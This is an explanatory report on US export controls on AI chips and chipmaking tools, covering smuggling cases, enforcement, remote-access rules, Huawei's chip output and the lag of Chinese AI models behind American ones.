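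The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed they were investigating possible crimes. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled technology without a licence. One of the six is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies that the unit diverted chips. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

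Experts disagree about how much the US listing of Megaspeed achieves. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, said it would have almost no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the listing left out a provision that covers goods made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that officials will refuse any licence Megaspeed requests.

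Reuters then obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, including $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the records do not show hardware reaching China. Some of the largest entries are for computing power that Alibaba's unit was to use in overseas data centres, which earlier US rules did not fully cover.

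Nvidia has changed its public position on chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 3 December 2026 he admitted to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

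### Who enforces the controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the chip controls along with all other American controls on dual-use goods. Its annual budget was $191 million in June 2025, according to CNAS. The servers in the Super Micro indictment cost 13 times as much. About $55 million of the budget went to export enforcement, less than half the estimated $140 million that smugglers made from three reported deals. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on controls against Russia and new rules on chips. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64%.

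More funding would not solve every enforcement problem. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that inspectors counted non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. Nvidia and Super Micro know who first buys their products, but nobody has a complete record of later sales. The Center for a New American Security wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a notice each time controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change owners. It also suggests that chips periodically send their maker evidence that they are not in China.

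Informants may be cheaper than inspectors, and one may have exposed the Toshiba sale. CNAS proposes rewards for people who report illegal chip exports. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has helped to bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Chip smuggling involves brokers, shippers and warehouse staff in several countries, any of whom could earn more from a reward than from their share of a deal.

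## How have chip export rules changed as buyers found other routes?

Smugglers broke the American chip rules, but Chinese companies also obtained a lot of computing power lawfully. They bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under the limits, and they rented chips in countries the limits did not cover. The US government rewrote its rules several times to close these routes. It also loosened the rules, and by 2026 it was licensing sales to China that it had earlier forbidden.

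| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia made modified versions for China |
| October 2023 | Redrew the limits and covered Chinese-owned buyers in other countries | Chinese firms rented chips from foreign data centres |
| January 2025 | Required licences worldwide, with quotas for most countries | Officials said in May 2025 that they would not enforce it |
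| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Officials reversed the decision in July |
| December 2025 | Allowed licensed sales of the stronger H200 | Officials approved about 880,000 chips in six months, but few had shipped by July |
| November 2026 | Required licences to supply data centres that rent to Chinese firms on a large scale | At least one Chinese firm cancelled a lease |

### Chips made to fit under the limit

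The October 2022 controls were the biggest change in decades to American policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. They applied to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on two of its models and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, with nearly all their processing power intact.

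A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the link speed threshold with limits based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A further test of performance per unit of chip area made it harder to get round the limit with smaller chips.

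Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but slightly faster memory, so it is more useful for inference than you would expect from its TPP. A manufacturer can meet a limit on one property of a chip by reducing that property and keeping the others.

The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences for them, and Jensen Huang said American companies needed to be able to compete in China, Fortune (2025) reported. Some former officials objected that the administration was bargaining away security decisions for trade concessions or revenue.

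### Renting chips in another country

The 2023 rule also covered sales to much of the Middle East, and sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that this requirement still applies. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but a Singaporean company could buy them without one and rent time on them to Chinese customers.

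In this kind of remote access, the Chinese customer's engineers send data and programs to the foreign data centre and get back a trained model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had advised that its rules did not cover such services because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

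Some of these deals may have been unlawful. The 2023 rule restricted chips supplied "for" a Chinese company, and in November 2026 the Bureau said this had always included cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told firms that had broken the rule to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Deals that gave a Chinese company a smaller share were generally lawful until that month.

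Smuggled chips undermine a government's attempt to limit a rival for longer than rented chips do, because they can serve their new owner for years. Rented chips stay with an operator who can cancel the contract and will need American chips in the future. But during the rental they can supply as much computing as owned chips, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them.

### The worldwide rule that officials never enforced

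In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration tried to cover third countries all at once. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted eighteen allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. For many other countries, officials would approve licences by default up to a quota, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

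The basic quota was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips per country, and a government could double it by signing an agreement on export controls and technology security. Companies that met certain security requirements could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*. The quotas would have limited remote access by capping the number of chips available to rent in each host country, without identifying each data centre's customers. They would also have restricted countries that had no Chinese customers.

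Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the administration kept the older controls and warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies would be a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign firm that did this training could end up on the Entity List. But an exporter that saw no such sign could go on supplying a data centre without a licence. The formal replacement took another 18 months, and in the meantime data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese firms could rent them, Reuters reported.

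### The limit loosened from inside

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It has the same TPP as an H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Officials appear to have concluded that managed sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty.

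The formal policy followed in January 2026. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would judge license applications case by case. It capped the volume of each product sold to China at half of what the maker sold in the United States and required checks on who would use the chips remotely.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to sell (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. If each approved chip matched an H100,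 together they would provide a third more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025.

Export licences are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures on 19 November 2026, the day the new rule on remote access took effect. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

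By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, partly because of security concerns in Beijing, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported that an American official told lawmakers in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The largest legal opening since 2022 therefore seems to have added little to China's compute, mainly because of decisions outside Washington.

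The episode still matters for the design of any lasting limit because the government that set this one was itself ready to permit sales on a scale comparable to the smuggling. The rubber and oil agreements, by contrast, weakened because outsiders sold more. A host country that Washington asks to turn away Chinese customers can reasonably ask why American companies may sell to them directly.

### The rule of November 2026

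The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau said the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around chip export controls through data centres in third countries. It also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

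Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are among the 22 embargoed countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each.

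Running at full speed, that many H100s would need about 21 years to repeat Grok 4's training run and about ten months to repeat GPT-4's. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips without a licence. But it would do little to enforce the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, because the same chips could reach it in just over two weeks.

Several details extend the rule beyond the first sale:

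- **Chips already abroad.** If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies, the change counts as a new transfer and needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.
- **Customer checks.** A supplier must find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, regulators presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
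- **Intermediaries.** The limit also covers customers that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- **Linked sites.** Data centres that pool their work count as one.

Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier reports it. This probably helps online shops and social media companies, but systems that generate new content do not qualify.

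The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to the National Law Review (2026). Officials will weigh how well each country controls its exports and cooperates with the Bureau. CoCom's members similarly offered neutral countries easier trade in return for better controls.

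The United Arab Emirates has the most favourable terms of the countries subject to chip export licensing. Most shipments there require a licence, but officials presume approval, and chips for certain pre-approved companies don't need a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. It can blacklist the foreign firms involved. The threat of import restrictions resembles the ozone treaty's trade bans more closely than anything in the earlier chip rules did. But the parties to that treaty agreed on their obligations together, while the US wrote this rule alone and will judge which countries tolerate evasion.

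Another change affects chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments while they waited for licences, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips, which a data centre in Indonesia was going to install for use from 2027. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, warned that the rules could slow the development of new Chinese models in the short term. These early reactions show that the rule has made renting harder, but the Bureau can license any of these deals, so the rule's long-term effect depends on how many applications it approves.

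The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which implies that it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the rule. The Bureau's older power over chip shipments has a firmer legal basis, and most of the new rule relies on it.

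### Why host countries do not copy the limit

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects and has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to obey the new American rules as a condition of buying American chips rather than as Malaysian policy. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reported his reasoning that Malaysia does not make the chips and that anyone who wants them must accept the seller's terms.

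The Malaysian government objects to companies importing chips and then re-exporting them illegally, and it has controlled exports of American AI chips since 2025, after pressure from Washington. It is less clear whether any law restricts renting the chips to foreigners inside Malaysia. When reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian unit on 12 November, Johari said he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Within a week, the government was investigating the unit, though Johari said he had seen no documents proving that tenants had re-exported chips.

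Malaysian officials also lack the information to enforce a limit on customers. Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of buyers. Operators have never had to name their customers, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with them. In The Straits Times's *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), an analyst says some landlords provide only the building and power and may not know who uses the machines.

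Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use and who their main customers are. The requirement would cover only chips under American export controls. The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, well after the American deadline in February.

Power use is a poor way to count chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, so 10 megawatts of chip power could mean about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Cooling and other equipment also draw power, and a chip's actual use varies with its workload. To count chips accurately, inspectors would have to visit sites and check serial numbers, and Johari has not said whether the law would provide for either. Power data would still reveal large discrepancies,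 such as a site that imported thousands of chips but draws almost no power.

Singapore has relied on its own criminal law. According to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025), Singapore police raided 22 locations in early 2025 and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a $390 million case involving servers that may have held Nvidia chips. A government can use fraud law to punish buyers who lie to suppliers to get around a foreign export limit, even if it hasn't adopted that limit itself.

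### Bills before Congress

In November 2026, Huang briefly lost his job at Nvidia over the Megaspeed scandal, which also strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

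One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That ban would not by itself stop H200 sales. The bill would also restrict remote access, which could settle some of the doubts about the Bureau's authority. A House committee approved an earlier version 42 to 2 in January, which included a two-year ban and would have let Congress block chip exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Another of the bills, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment.

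The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March, arguing that the mechanisms were untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia also opposed mandatory tracking, although it had already built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American audits. Tracking would help expose smuggling but not remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it to be.

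## Can a country cut off from chips make its own, and has its AI fallen behind?

A government whose companies cannot import or rent enough AI chips can try to make them at home, and China is the main test of how well that works. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. Yet the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only about three to nine months on most measurements.

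### The stages that hold China back

To make an AI chip, a country needs machines that print fine patterns on silicon, a factory that makes few errors, and fast memory beside the processor. China's weaknesses differ across these three areas.

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to print the finest chip patterns. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia has chosen for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

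Even so, SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei would need at most 20,000.

Defects limit how large those processors can be. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good processors drops exponentially with their size:

yield = e^(−DA)

Here A is the area of the processor and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres come out good. At the same defect rate, only 12% of processors with an area of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print, would come out good.

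Huawei's designs seem to reflect this. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size raises the yield from 18% to 35%. But on paper, a 950 has about half of an H100's computing power, while a 910C has about four-fifths.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's biggest maker of ordinary memory, is trying to replace that supply, but no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Huawei also sells a version of the 950, the 950PR, that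 uses slower memory.

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. The last column converts Epoch's chip numbers into H100 equivalents (H100e), counting a 910C as 0.8 and a 950 as 0.5.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
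| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of Huawei's compute in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and the estimate for Chinese HBM looks optimistic compared with the Tom's Hardware report. Without the compute that relies on Chinese HBM, the total would be about 760,000 H100e.

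Some of the processors were foreign too. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the American controls. Part of what now counts as Chinese production therefore comes from stock that Huawei obtained in earlier years despite the controls.

### How far the estimates differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million in an aggressive scenario. At the same conversion rates, that is 650,000 or 1.3 million H100e. Bloomberg had reported a plan for about 600,000 of the 910C alone, or 480,000 H100e, in an article that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as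 Nvidia wavers in China*. The plausible range for 2026 is therefore about half a million to 1.3 million H100e.

The estimates for 2025 varied even more. The US Commerce Department put China's output at 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put it at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire treated 800,000 as an extreme assumption, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. American officials may have underestimated the company by a factor of four, but so many parts came from abroad that any error was as much about stockpiles as about factories.

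Other Chinese firms add little. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute, which would bring the national total for 2026 to around 1.1 million H100e. Cambricon, one of Huawei's larger rivals, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to about 75,000 H100e based on McGuire's figures for its best chip.

After the foreign memory runs out, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM and whatever smugglers can supply. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under a million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The projection leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up more than two-fifths of Huawei's compute this year, though Huawei's published plans include no more of them. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

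Even the optimistic figure is small compared with Nvidia's, but that gap matters mainly in a race. For a limit set at a fixed amount of compute, the absolute quantity matters more. Output of 12 to 18 million H100e in a single year would be at least half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output alone, if pooled and run at full speed, could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about a week.

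In practice, Huawei's chips are hard to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not finish a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers had found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, rather than the 80% its specifications suggest. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is years less mature than Nvidia's but could improve as more Chinese developers use it.

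Huawei also compensates by wiring many chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can meet some of that extra demand. But electricity cannot replace missing chips, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, though the Horinger centre could in principle repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten weeks.

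### The tools that allies went on selling

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips. Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands could still sell machines to Chinese factories that their American competitors had to refuse. Japan introduced its own controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Some of those machines filled older orders, and many went to factories that make ordinary chips, so the rise overstates how much equipment reached advanced production.

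Like the Dutch rubber growers, the allied toolmakers were outsiders, but they already made equivalent machines and could sell more immediately.

The allies' rules still only partly match. Huawei's long-term plan for getting past the lithography barrier is to stack processors, and Epoch AI reviewed the tools for doing this in September 2026.

| Step in stacking processors | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
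|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam Research only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Bonding whole wafers together | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding single processors to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |

The first row shows the problem most clearly. When the United States forbids Lam Research to sell a Chinese factory an etching tool, the factory can ask Tokyo Electron for one instead. If the Japanese tool is as good and available in sufficient numbers, the American control would fail the US government's own test of foreign availability.

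Sales figures suggest that China is buying what it can. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, when the company's orders reached a record €250 million. Orders for its most precise bonding machines more than doubled again in early 2026. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, since Besi's customers also make other kinds of chip.

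Huawei can probably stack two layers with the open tools, but it needs controlled equipment to add more layers or reduce defects. It plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own.

Controls on equipment have worked best where a single foreign company makes the machine and its government agrees to withhold it, as with EUV. They have leaked where firms in several countries make substitutes, as the National Academies panel found with CoCom in the 1980s. Changes in US policy make agreement harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to follow.

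### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators often express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

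The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses a different method and runs its own tests, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. DeepSeek's own paper puts the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

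According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models from any country were four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI puts their lag at four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures suggest that China's gap may have narrowed in the first half of 2026. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

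The gap between Chinese and American AI also looks small just after a Chinese release and large just after an American one. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat the leading American models in one test of web programming, prompting Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By September it had slipped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

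The gap often looks smaller in percentage points than in months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. That gap of about 3% was down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But the remaining questions get harder as models approach the top of a benchmark, so two points can represent months of progress.

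Some abilities, such as hacking, lag much more than the average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to penetrate fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test of 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

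But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If a government wants to keep such an ability from its rivals, a lead of months will only delay them. The gap also limits how long one country could slow down on its own. In an essay that Qian discusses, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. A lead of seven or eight months would allow only a short slowdown.

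### Less compute, but a smaller lag than expected

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Google alone owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, more than twice what all of China had at the end of 2025.

A gap of seven or eight months is surprisingly small, about half what a rough calculation predicts. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If a model's ability depended only on its training compute, and both countries devoted the same share of their chips to their largest runs, a sevenfold shortage would put China log 7 / log 5, or about 1.2 years (14 to 15 months), behind.

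Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers have found methods that need less compute, and American officials accuse them of copying abilities from American models. The developers also rent chips abroad, which customs data record as imports by the host country. And they may devote a larger share of their compute to training, because they have fewer paying users to serve.

### Did the controls work?

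McGuire argues that the American lead in AI rests on chips, because China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, methods and electricity. Controls on equipment have kept SMIC from making better chips, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has kept Huawei from making many. He therefore opposed the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Three million of them in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

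His forecasts have held up fairly well. Even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei would produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's later estimate is slightly lower. But he may have misjudged why Beijing was blocking imports of the weaker H20. He thought it was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but Beijing was also wary of the stronger H200, so it may simply want its companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that somewhat weakens their AI.

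McGuire's case would look much weaker if Huawei's output grew faster than Nvidia's for several years without foreign memory. It would also be weaker if Chinese models caught up and stayed level while the compute gap kept widening, because chips would then matter less than he thinks.

Chatham House, a British think tank, accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies but argues that they alone will not stop China's progress. Smugglers evade them, and developers can now improve models with better methods as well as more chips. DeepSeek, for example, released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Chatham House adds that countries also compete on how widely they use AI, where small and cheap models may be good enough. It would keep the controls and add compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on who can use the most powerful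 models.

A weakness of this argument is that American companies can adopt better methods too. If both sides become more efficient, the side with more chips still has the advantage. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named its lack of compute as its main constraint. The strongest evidence against Chatham House's view would be a gap that widened steadily as the remaining routes to foreign chips closed.

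McGuire and Chatham House disagree less than they appear to, because McGuire's evidence is mostly about hardware, where China's lag is long and growing, and Chatham House's is mostly about models, where the lag is months. They do disagree about how much a shortage of chips will slow China's progress on models in the future.

Another objection to controls is that they encourage China to build its own industry. In December 2025 the market research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. By August it expected nearly 90%, according to its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which says that trade restrictions have sped up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has also brought forward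 its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market would rise even if they made no more chips than before, because Nvidia now sells almost nothing there. Beijing also pushes companies to buy domestic chips, and it set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the chip controls. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and more urgency, but nobody knows how much sooner they will catch up as a result.

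### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody has a baseline measurement of the model gap from before the controls, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023. The controls also never cut China off completely. Smuggled chips supply perhaps a third of its compute, and Chinese firms lawfully bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, according to Epoch AI.

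Money is another explanation. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Such firms might have bought far fewer chips than their American competitors even without controls. But McGuire says China's large cloud companies spend little because they cannot get chips. Both explanations could be true, and the spending figures alone are not enough to distinguish them.

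One can still roughly estimate the effect. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China had kept that share of the world's AI compute, it would have two to two and a half times as much as it has now. By the same conversion as before, that equals five to seven months of progress. But the conversion predicted a lag about twice as long as the real one, so three months may be closer. Both figures could be too high, because American companies' spending would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

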